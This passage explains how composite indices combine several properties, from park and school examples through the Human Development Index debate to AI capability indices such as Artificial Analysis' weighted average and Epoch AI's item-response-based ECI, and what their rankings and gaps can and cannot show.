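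The correction also puts everyone's answers on the average respondent's scale, and the steps on that scale may be unequal. If they are, corrected scores of 80 for Ann and Bob would still show the same satisfaction, but Bond and Lang could reverse some comparisons of averages by relabelling the common scale.

Changes over time are harder still to correct. When 2,472 of the respondents answered the calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, about 89% of the variation in stretchers persisted but only 55% of the variation in shifters. The same person's numbers may therefore change meaning over the years. In the United States, women's reported happiness fell relative to men's between 1972 and 2006. Women may have become less happy, or social progress may have led them to expect more before calling themselves "very happy". The survey offered only three answers, so Bond and Lang could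 not test which explanation is right.

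## Indices that combine several properties

A composite index uses an explicit formula to combine an item's scores on several properties into one number. Governments and researchers use such indices to rank countries by development, for instance, or rivers by water quality. Readers can at least inspect how the formula weighs the properties. When someone rates her life from 0 to 10, she also has to weigh her health, work and friendships against one another, but the survey does not record how she did it.

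An index's formula combines each item's separate scores into one number, so any two items can be compared on the index, just as any two words can be compared by their number of letters. To conclude that one country is more developed than another, we also need a reason to think that the formula sets the right trade-offs between the properties.

### Three steps to one number

Suppose a city wants to rank its parks by their woodland, in hectares, and their paths, in kilometres. It can do this in three steps:

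1. Normalising puts the two properties on similar scales. The city might divide woodland by 10 hectares and paths by 5 kilometres, the largest amounts in any of its parks, so that no score is higher than 1.
2. Weighting sets how much each normalised score counts, say half each.
3. Aggregating combines the weighted scores, for example by adding them.

A hectare of woodland adds 0.05 to a park's index and a kilometre of path adds 0.1, so a kilometre is worth two hectares. If the city gives woodland twice the weight of paths, a kilometre is worth only one hectare. It is also worth one hectare if the city keeps the weights equal but divides woodland by 5 hectares instead of 10. Dividing and weighting are therefore two ways to set the same rate of exchange between woodland and paths. Equal weights aren't neutral, because with the original divisors they make 10 hectares of woodland worth as much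 as 5 kilometres of path.

Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* surveys how researchers have built environmental indices. Some divide each pollutant's level by a target or by its level in a base year. Others subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation. Welsch finds that researchers pair these methods with different ways of aggregating largely unsystematically, although the choice of pairing can change how the same two situations rank.

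Sometimes there is a good reason for the rate at which an index converts one property into another. Phosphorus and nitrogen both cause eutrophication, the overgrowth of plants and algae in water with too many nutrients, and a tonne of nitrogen has about a tenth of the effect of a tonne of phosphorus. If that estimate is right, an index that adds the phosphorus to a tenth of the nitrogen measures the pressure towards eutrophication, and a higher value in one year than in another means that the pressure was greater that year.

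When researchers want an index of "pollution" in general, no such effect connects the properties. They may ask experts or the public for weights, or estimate them from a statistical model, as in some AI capability indices. A poll can justify a claim about how bad people consider each kind of pollution, but showing that they are right takes a further argument.

### How far one property makes up for another

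The aggregation step matters even after everyone has agreed on the scales and weights. Suppose an inspector scores two schools from 0 to 1 for teaching and for safety. School P gets (0.9, 0.3) and school Q gets (0.55, 0.55). With equal weights, three common rules give these results:

| Rule | P | Q | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by two | 0.60 | 0.55 | P |
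| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the square root | 0.52 | 0.55 | Q |
| Minimum: take the lower score | 0.30 | 0.55 | Q |

The rules differ in compensation, which is how much a high score on one property makes up for a low score on another. Under the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in teaching always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in safety. Under the geometric mean, the gain needed depends on the school's scores. School P's teaching score is three times its safety score, so offsetting a small loss in safety takes a gain in teaching about three times as large. At School Q, the gain needed is about the same size as the loss.

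The minimum allows no compensation between properties. P would still score 0.3 even if its teaching were perfect, which conflicts with the Strong Pareto principle that Hedden and Muñoz defend. But the minimum may suit a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. The right rule for the schools depends on what the inspector wants to compare, which cannot be determined from the scores. Perhaps some pairs of properties should not offset each other, which matters for AI safety indices.

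Researchers could try to avoid exchange rates by counting the properties on which one item beats another. Welsch shows how this can fail, using three pollutants measured in three successive periods at levels of (2, 6, 3), (4, 4, 4) and (1, 5, 5). Two of the three pollutants rise from the first period to the second, and two rise from the second to the third. Yet two are lower in the third period than in the first. The comparisons form a circle, as Ann's, Bob's and Cat's votes did.

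### Rankings that depend on the units

Skipping the normalising step doesn't avoid the choice of rates either. Take two parks, also called P and Q. P has 4 hectares of woodland and 1 kilometre of path, and Q has 2 hectares and 2.5 kilometres. Here is what happens if we average the raw numbers and then measure the paths in units of 100 metres, which multiplies those numbers by ten:

| Unit for paths | Profile of P | Profile of Q | Arithmetic means | Geometric means |
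|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilometre | (4, 1) | (2, 2.5) | 2.5 and 2.25 | 2.00 and 2.24 |
| 100 metres | (4, 10) | (2, 25) | 7 and 13.5 | 6.32 and 7.07 |

The arithmetic mean ranks park P higher in kilometres but park Q higher in the smaller unit. The geometric mean ranks Q higher in both units. Changing the unit multiplies both parks' results by the square root of ten, so their order stays the same.

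Welsch finds the same reversal in Dutch data. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare while phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310 kilotonnes. The average fell from 258 to 255, so by this measure the environment improved. If we express the phosphorus as the amount of nitrogen with the same effect, it rises from 3,060 to 3,100, and the average rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls whichever unit we use.

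Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, give a general account of which indices avoid such reversals. For properties like woodland and paths, which have fixed zeros but separate units, the result depends on these assumptions:

- Somebody has a complete and transitive ordering of all profiles of positive amounts.
- The ordering is continuous, so gradual changes in a profile do not make its place in the ranking jump.
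- More of a property always makes a profile better (or always worse, for pollutants).
- The ordering of two profiles stays the same if we choose a new unit for each property separately.

The ordering must then be that of a weighted geometric mean, which raises each amount to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. If doubling the woodland in one park exactly makes up for halving its paths, it must do so in every park, because changing the two units can turn the first park's profile into any other pair of positive numbers. The same argument applies to every other pair of percentage changes, and only a weighted geometric mean keeps all these trade-offs the same in every park.

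Other kinds of scale give different results:

| What we can choose for each property | Indices whose rankings never reverse |
|---|---|
| Its own unit, with a fixed zero | Weighted geometric means |
| Its own zero, with one unit for all | Weighted sums |
| Its own zero and its own unit | Only those in which a single property decides |

Multiplying requires a fixed zero, as it did with Ann's and Bob's utilities. Ebert and Welsch (2003), in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität*, imagine that Berlin warms from 20 °C to 30 °C while New York cools from 27.5 °C to 18 °C. The average rises from 23.75 °C to 24 °C, and it also rises in Fahrenheit. The product of the two temperatures falls from 550 to 540 in Celsius but rises in kelvins.

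The result in the last row of the table resembles Arrow's theorem, with properties in place of people. It is also a problem for water-quality indices that combine temperature with the amount of a pollutant. Welsch points out that if we can choose the zero and unit for temperature and the unit for the pollutant, such an index meets the conditions only if it ignores either temperature or the pollutant. In *Measuring the Immeasurable*, Böhringer and Jochem (2006) reviewed the sustainability indices that governments use and concluded that they fail basic scientific requirements, which makes them "rather useless if not misleading" as policy advice.

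These results don't show that the profiles are comparable, because the first assumption already implies that they are, and they don't determine the weights. If we drop completeness, we can satisfy the other conditions without an average by ranking the parks as we ranked the tenant's flats. That ordering stays the same when the units change, but it leaves P and Q unranked.

The requirement about units is also too strict when we know the exchange rate. If a kilometre of path is worth two hectares of woodland, then 100 metres is worth 0.2 hectares. Measured in equivalent hectares of woodland, P gets 4 + 2 = 6 and Q gets 2 + 5 = 7, whichever unit we use for the paths. Nebel made the same point with utils and shmutils. Welsch accepts it for cases like phosphorus and nitrogen, and treats the theorem as a guide for properties with no known rate. But even for those properties the geometric mean isn't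 neutral, because using it commits us to the same percentage exchange rate for every park.

### Averaging computer benchmarks

Computer scientists had the same problem when they compared machines. A benchmark is a standard program for measuring a computer's speed. To summarise a machine's results on several benchmarks, they often divided its time on each one by a reference machine's time, then averaged the ratios. In a 1986 article, *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued that this average must be a geometric mean.

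Suppose computer A runs one program in 1 second and another in 100 seconds, and computer B takes 10 seconds for each. If A is the reference, dividing B's times by A's gives ratios of 10 and 0.1. Their arithmetic mean is 5.05, so B appears to take about five times as long as A. If B is the reference, the ratios are 0.1 and 10, and A appears to take about five times as long as B. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both cases.

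Fleming and Wallace derived the geometric mean from three assumptions. First, the average of equal results is that same result. Second, the order of the results doesn't affect the average. Third, if we multiply two lists of results entry by entry, the average of the new list is the product of the two original averages.

1. By the third assumption, M(x, y) × M(y, x) = M(xy, yx).
2. Since xy and yx are equal, the first assumption makes the right-hand side xy.
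3. By the second assumption, M(x, y) and M(y, x) are equal, so each is the square root of xy.

The third assumption makes the choice of reference machine irrelevant, because switching reference machines multiplies every computer's average by the same number. This assumption is reasonable if the ratios are all we have. But someone who needs to run both programs once will wait 101 seconds with A and 20 with B, so B is faster for that purpose, and the geometric mean doesn't show this. The two programs' running times are amounts of the same quantity, so we can add them without normalising. The theorem establishes how to average ratios under its assumptions, but it doesn't establish that a computer buyer needs an average of ratios.

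### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published its Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990. The index combines health, education and standard of living. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the minimum and maximum for each indicator:

| Dimension | Indicator | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
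| Education | Schooling a child can expect | 0 years | 18 years |
| Education | Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years |
| Standard of living | National income per person | $100 | $75,000 |

A country's score on an indicator is its value minus the minimum, divided by the maximum minus the minimum. For income, UNDP first takes logarithms, so an extra dollar counts for less in a richer country. The education score is the arithmetic mean of its two indicator scores, and the HDI is the geometric mean of the three dimension scores.

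Benin's life expectancy of 60.8 years gives it a health score of (60.8 − 20)/(85 − 20), or about 0.628. Its education score is 0.396 and its income score is 0.550. Benin's Human Development Index (HDI) is the cube root of the product of these three scores, or 0.515.

Until 2010, UNDP calculated the Human Development Index as the arithmetic mean of its three dimensions. It changed the formula because a gain in one dimension's score always offset an equal loss in another. It still allows such offsetting within education, on the grounds that many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get all their children into school.

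Ebert and Welsch's theorem doesn't settle which mean is better for the HDI, because changing the units doesn't affect the HDI under either one. If we measure life expectancy in months, we also convert the minimum and maximum to months, and the health score stays the same. The geometric mean does make the ranking less dependent on some of the maximums. With it, raising the maximum life expectancy from 85 to 90 would multiply the HDI of every country below the old maximum by the same number, so their order would not change.

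The choice of minimum can still change which country has the higher HDI. Suppose life expectancy is 60 in one country and 50 in another, and the product of the other two scores is 25% higher in the second country. With a minimum of 20, the first country's health score is a third higher (40/30), so its HDI is higher. With a minimum of 0, its health score is only a fifth higher (60/50), so the second country's HDI is higher. UNDP calls its minimums "natural zeros" and chose 20 because no country had a lower life expectancy in the twentieth century. That is a sensible reason not to set the minimum above 20, but it doesn't rule out a lower one.

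### What a year of life is worth in the index

Any formula that combines income with life expectancy implies a price for a year of life. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's HDI constant if its life expectancy fell by a year. We can derive this price from the current formula. Let y be income per person and L life expectancy. A small change in L changes the health score by a proportion of 1/(L − 20) per year. A small change in y changes the income score by a proportion of 1/(y × ln(y/100)) per dollar. The HDI stays constant when the two proportional changes cancel out, so

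price of one year = y × ln(y/100) / (L − 20).

For Benin, with an income of $3,806, this is about $340 per person per year, or 9% of income. If the index used an arithmetic mean with the same minimums and maximums, the amount would be about 10% of income in every country.

The prices in the 2010 index were far more extreme. Ravallion found that the index valued a year of life at about $9,000 in the richest countries, $5.51 in Liberia and $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country. Zimbabwe's price was so low because its income was barely above UNDP's minimum at the time, so the logarithm in the formula was close to zero. A policy that cut life expectancy there by a year but raised annual income by 52 cents per person would have increased the country's HDI. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the price of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human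 Development Index* (2012) adds that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns.

Rodríguez, UNDP's head of research on human development, replied to this criticism in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. Rodríguez argues that the HDI is meant to measure capabilities, the conditions people have for leading meaningful lives of their own choosing, rather than welfare or what people would pay to live longer. Income adds a lot to capabilities when people lack food and shelter, but very little once they are rich, so it takes far more income to match a year of life in a rich country than in a poor one. Rodríguez also defends the geometric mean with the example of a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic. The country should now give health more priority than before, but under the arithmetic mean the value of an improvement in health does not depend on how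 bad health already is.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, points out a tension in this defence. Rodríguez objects to calculating the trade-offs, but the case for the geometric mean is also about trade-offs, because a trade-off is the rate at which one dimension can substitute for another.

Rodríguez is right that the prices need not match what people would pay, because capabilities are a different covering value from welfare. But a price in capabilities needs a justification too. The index priced an extra year of life in Zimbabwe at 51 cents a year, so UNDP would have to show that 52 cents a year did more for the average Zimbabwean's opportunities than another year of life, which is hard to believe. The declining importance of income may explain why the price is high in rich countries, but it doesn't explain the price in Zimbabwe, which depended on where UNDP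 happened to set the minimum income.

Ravallion prefers an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which raises each dimension's score to a power, such as one-half, before taking the arithmetic mean. Like the geometric mean, this index makes improvements count for more where a score is low, but a score near zero doesn't pull the whole index towards zero. The two formulas can rank the schools differently. The average of the square roots is 0.748 for P and 0.742 for Q, so P ranks higher, whereas Q ranks higher on the geometric mean.

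*The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings. According to *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index*, however, the competing methods rank most countries in much the same way. One likely reason is that countries where people live long also tend to be rich and well educated. This high correlation, which Kovacevic (2010) lists among the common criticisms of the HDI in *Review of HDI Critiques and Potential Improvements*, makes the ranking of countries fairly insensitive to the formula. But a government choosing between a clinic and a factory has to weigh health against income, and the formulas can rank those two options in opposite orders.

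### Rankings that survive other weights

We can often compare two items without knowing the right weights. These figures come from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025):

| Country | Life expectancy | Expected schooling | Adults' schooling | Income per person | HDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 80.0 | 13.4 | 11.9 | $36,096 | 0.858 |
| Panama | 79.6 | 13.3 | 10.8 | $34,385 | 0.839 |
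| Brunei | 75.3 | 13.7 | 9.3 | $75,827 | 0.837 |
| Kazakhstan | 74.4 | 14.0 | 12.5 | $30,989 | 0.837 |
| Costa Rica | 80.8 | 16.3 | 8.8 | $23,417 | 0.833 |

One item dominates another if it does at least as well on every property and better on at least one. Oman dominates Panama because it is ahead on all four indicators. Oman stays ahead whatever positive weights we choose and whichever of the two means we use. We don't need to normalise the indicators to establish dominance, because any rescaling that keeps the order of each indicator also preserves the dominance.

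Dominance becomes rare as the number of properties grows. If the properties were unrelated and had no ties, the chance that one of two random items dominates the other would be 1/2 with two properties, 1/4 with three and 1/512 with ten. Dominance is more common than this among countries because the HDI's components are correlated, which is also a common complaint of its critics.

When neither item dominates, we can test how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. If the inspector's index gives teaching a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, the arithmetic mean for school P is 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w), or 0.3 + 0.6w. Q scores 0.55 whatever the weights, so P is ahead if teaching gets more than about 42% of the weight. With a weighted geometric mean, P is ahead if teaching gets more than about 55%. If everyone agrees that teaching should get at least 60%, P scores higher with either mean. If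 reasonable weights run from 40% to 60%, the test leaves the schools unranked.

With three or more properties, we only have to check the most extreme weightings to know whether one item is ahead of another under all of them. This is because the gap between two weighted arithmetic means changes at a constant rate as the weights change. If each of the HDI's three dimensions must get at least 20% of the weight, the extreme cases give one dimension 60% and the other two 20% each. Oman is ahead of Costa Rica in all three cases, even though Costa Rica has the higher life expectancy, so Oman is ahead under every permitted weighting. The same check works for weighted geometric means.

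Brunei and Kazakhstan have the same HDI score to three decimal places, but Brunei is much richer and its adults have had less schooling. Brunei moves ahead if income gets 60% of the weight, and Kazakhstan does if education gets 60%. The tie therefore depends on UNDP's choice of formula and doesn't show that the two countries are equally developed. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar case with its new Nature Relationship Index. The countries with the lowest and the highest levels of human development get almost the same score on it, 0.62 and 0.61, but have different strengths.

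These tests compare items only where the scoring rules agree, and their results depend on which weights we count as reasonable. If the permitted range is too narrow, the rankings that hold across it may only reflect what the people who chose it already believed. Welsch suggests computing many indices that normalise and aggregate differently, and treating the share that show an improvement as a sort of likelihood that things have improved. A unanimous result would be useful. But if 90 out of 100 formulas show an improvement, that doesn't make an improvement 90% likely, because the 90 may be minor variations on one formula.

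Neither test checks whether the index includes the right properties. *Composite environmental indices* notes that some indicators can make a country's environment look better or worse depending on how developed the country is. Even Oman's dominance over Panama depends on the list of indicators. If UNDP added forest cover, Panama would be far ahead on that property, and we would need a rate of exchange to compare the two countries.

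## AI capability indices

Indices similar to UNDP's country index now rank AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. They combine results from AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of graded tasks. Much of what we said about parks and countries also applies to these indices. However, many researchers suspect that something like general capability makes a model good at both coding and physics, whereas nobody thinks that a hidden quantity gives a park both its woodland and its paths. If they are right, an AI index might estimate that capability instead of just summarising the benchmark results.

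The two best-known AI capability indices use benchmark scores differently. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, published by a company that tests AI models, is defined as a weighted average of the scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates a hidden quantity that is supposed to explain them.

### An average by definition

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the nine components of version 5.0.1, which the company has used since November 2026:

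| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Carry out office projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes to open-source software | 15% |
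| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks in a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Do scientific research tasks in a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts (10%) without making up answers (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

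The weights set rates of exchange, as they did for woodland and paths. One point on Terminal-Bench-Science makes up for three on GDP.pdf.

AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its result is an Elo rating, a type of score borrowed from chess that depends on how a model's work fares against other models' work. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 percentage points on that component and 0.75 points to the index, the same amount a 15-point lead on GDP.pdf would add to the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same Elo lead would add as much to the index as a 30-point lead on GDP.pdf.

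The choice of benchmarks also affects how models compare on an index. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, describes a week of revisions to Artificial Analysis's index in September 2026. At the start of the week, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61. Artificial Analysis then added new benchmarks and dropped one that had become too easy, which cut the lead to 57 to 55. Three days later it replaced two more benchmarks and announced that the models were tied at 53. One of the new benchmarks was Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra scored 59% and Fable 52% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

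Neither model had changed, and all three pairs of scores can be correct because each pair averages a different list of results. The company revised the index partly to use more private tests, whose questions models are less likely to have memorised. But as with Brunei and Kazakhstan, the equal scores of 53 came from different strengths. According to TRT Haber, Fable was stronger in knowledge work and scientific computing, and Astra was stronger in command-line tasks and workflow automation. Astra also cost $3.26 per task, while Fable cost $7.63.

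A model's total can hide large differences between its scores. In profiles by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, based on scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

### Estimating a hidden quantity

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. Capability is a latent variable in this method, meaning a quantity that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from its supposed effects. The effects are benchmark scores, and the formula that connects them to capability is

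score = σ(α(C − D)).

- C is the capability of the AI model.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which says how sharply it separates models whose capability is near its difficulty.
- σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%.

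The formula lets us compare models that nobody has tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an older model, A, scores 73% on an easy benchmark, and a newer one, B, scores 50% on a hard benchmark. A third model, M, has taken both and scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Let both slopes be 1, and set the difficulty of the easy benchmark at 0:

1. A's score of 73% puts its capability one unit above the easy benchmark, at 1.
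2. M's score of 88% puts its capability at 2.
3. M's score of 27% on the hard benchmark puts M one unit below it, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 3.
4. B's score of 50% puts its capability at the same level, 3.

B is therefore two units more capable than A. This assumes that M's two scores reflect the same capability. If the easy benchmark tests maths, the hard one tests coding and M is unusually good at coding, the hard benchmark will look easier than it is. B will then look less capable than it is.

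Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks together. They then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version of the method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model.

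Averaging results and estimating capability can lead to different conclusions from the same answers. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that averaging treats every question as equally informative, whereas item response theory can give different abilities to two models with the same accuracy. Suppose two questions both have difficulty 0, but one has a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 3, and two models each answer a different one correctly. Both models have an accuracy of 50%, but the one that answers the steeper question correctly has a most likely capability of about 0.45, and the other has about −0.45. The steeper question separates stronger models from weaker ones more sharply, so its answer counts for more.

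The formula also implies that, as long as the slopes are positive, a model with a higher C has a higher expected score on every benchmark. If the formula were exactly right, then apart from random error, we could rank models without choosing any weights. The case for treating the ECI as a measure of capability therefore depends on how closely real models follow this pattern.

### What the scores leave open

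The best-fitting capabilities are not unique. If we add the same number to every capability and every difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, because (C + d) − (D + d) = C − D. We can also divide every capability and difficulty by a positive number k and multiply every slope by k:

kα(C/k − D/k) = α(C − D).

The choice of zero point and unit does not affect any predicted score. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

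Calling one model "twice as capable" as another is therefore meaningless. GPT-5's score is about 1.46 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in Ho and colleagues' units (2.65 versus 1.81), but only about 1.15 times on the ECI. Ratios of differences stay the same when we move the zero or change the unit, as on any interval scale. For instance, o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in Ho and colleagues' results, and it would still be about halfway after either change.

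But the differences are meaningful only if we keep the assumed curve. Let K = e^C and B = e^D. The same formula then becomes

score = K^α / (K^α + B^α).

This version predicts the same score as the original for every model on every benchmark. But models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, which are evenly spaced on the original scale, are at about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the new one. Benchmark scores alone can't show which spacing is real.

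Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear and says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The two gains are equal in the sense that, on any one benchmark, each multiplies the ratio of expected success to expected failure by the same factor, which is about 2.2 for a benchmark with a slope of 0.08. This doesn't establish that they are equal amounts of capability, and Epoch AI warns that other things we care about need not be linear in ECI points.

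Researchers already treat differences in ECI scores as distances. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models and measured how far the tested models were behind the best public model at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 ECI points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. The finding that papers usually test weaker models depends only on ECI ranking the models correctly, but the comparison with the two Claude models and the yearly growth also depend on the spacing between scores being right. As checks, Gringras and Salahshoor also use the Artificial Analysis index and Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers.

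The spacing between models can change a lot even when their order hardly does. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted a similar capability scale to 782 models to measure how fast the price of a given level of capability was falling. Ten benchmarks linked the older models to the newer ones, and six showed signs that some models might have seen the questions in training. When Zhu refitted the scale without those six, the new ranking was almost identical to the old one, with a correlation of 0.998.

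However, Zhu's estimate of the yearly fall in log prices shrank by 0.40 under one treatment of measurement error and by 0.51 under another. These are large reductions, since all of Zhu's estimates lay between 0.34 and 0.89. Under a third treatment, the estimated reduction was 0.17, and the true reduction could have been zero. Zhu concludes that agreement about rankings does not justify claims about the size of the gaps.

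### What a five-point lead means

In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI of 174. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point lead is roughly four months of progress.

We can also convert the lead into expected benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the slopes of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI of abstract puzzles. The formula gives these scores:

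| ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

A five-point difference in ECI near a benchmark's difficulty corresponds to a difference of 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. Between ECI scores of 169 and 174, it corresponds to about 4 percentage points on WeirdML and less than 1 on ARC-AGI. So someone whose task is about as hard as these benchmarks would gain little from using a model that scores 174 instead of one that scores 169, even if the ECI were a perfect measure.

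Actual benchmark results vary even more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra by 69.9% to 65.5% on coding, 51.4% to 41.4% on business workflows, and 64.9% to 29.8% on controlling a simulated two-armed robot. A reader could not have predicted from the index scores of 174 and 169 that the lead would be 4 points in coding and 35 in robotics.

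A tie is just as uninformative for someone with one task. Later in November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. But according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says Astra passed a benchmark of legal assignments at more than twice Fable's rate. A law firm should care much more about that result than about the tie. Artificial Analysis (2026), meanwhile, ranked Astra second on its own index, not tied for first.

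Older data show that models with nearly equal ECI scores can also differ widely within a single subject. In figures Epoch AI published to help interpret the ECI, three models have scores between 138.57 and 138.59. On OTIS Mock AIME, a test of competition mathematics, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash got 73%, o3-mini got 64% and Claude Opus 4.1 got 40%. Some of these differences come from the settings, since Claude Opus 4.1 got 69% when it had more room to reason, which also raised its ECI to 140.63.

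The estimates are also uncertain. In one set of Epoch AI figures, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 169. That interval is about twice as wide as the gap between 169 and 174. A lead of this size is therefore not certain, though it may still be real, because errors in the estimates for two models can move together.

Both publishers also offer narrower indices for people with particular needs. Epoch AI has separate scores for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model has 160 for maths and 155 overall, it does as well on maths benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives different weights to largely the same benchmarks for different professions. AutomationBench-AA, for example, makes up 35% of the strategy and operations index but only 5% of the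 legal index. These indices are closer to what a user needs, but the legal index still depends on the relative weights of legal knowledge, reasoning and reading long contracts.

### Whether capability is one quantity

Ho and colleagues admit that their method assumes a single number can capture a model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case". They made this assumption to see whether the simplest version of the method would give informative results.

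The formula fits fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² was 0.71, so the predictions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it was 0.81. These are good results for a method that describes each model with one number, but the remaining variation could reflect real differences in what models are good at.

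Some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix problems in real software, Claude models did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images as well as text, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimised its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that involve images. If so, part of what the formula treats as error is information about the models' relative strengths and weaknesses that the index leaves out.

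Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tests the assumption more directly, using data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of July 6, 2026. Twelve benchmarks had enough results. Four of them were "economic" benchmarks, meant to resemble paid work, and Zhu asks whether these four measure anything beyond general ability at tests. The main analyses cover the 96 model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as a level of reasoning effort.

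The structural test uses factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more than factors from random data of the same size would. Only one factor passed, and the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, so by this test capability looks like one quantity.

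The predictive test is to predict models' scores on one benchmark from their scores on the other eleven. If capability were one quantity, summarising those eleven scores in one number, or factor, should work about as well as summarising them in three. With the simple linear methods that predicted best, the average squared error on the economic benchmarks was 0.037 lower with three factors than with one (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Zhu had rescaled the scores to have a variance of 1, so this improvement is about 4% of the variance. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better, but one factor did better on the economic benchmarks when the prediction methods were based on decision trees.

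These results are compatible because one factor can explain most of the differences between models while smaller factors still carry some useful information. The single index omits that information, but the loss appears small across the range of models Zhu studied.

Release date may also explain much of the strong first factor. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, taller children would know more words because they tend to be older, but height and vocabulary would still be two quantities. Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict and repeated the analysis. In a version with three factors, the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell by 14.9 percentage points from 74.5%, just short of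 the 15-point fall Zhu had predicted. The improvement in newer models therefore explains some of the pattern, but a good deal of it remains.

Zhu reports that Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in 29 models, while Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight in 60 models. The studies used different benchmarks and different rules for deciding how many factors to keep, so these counts don't settle how many capabilities there are.

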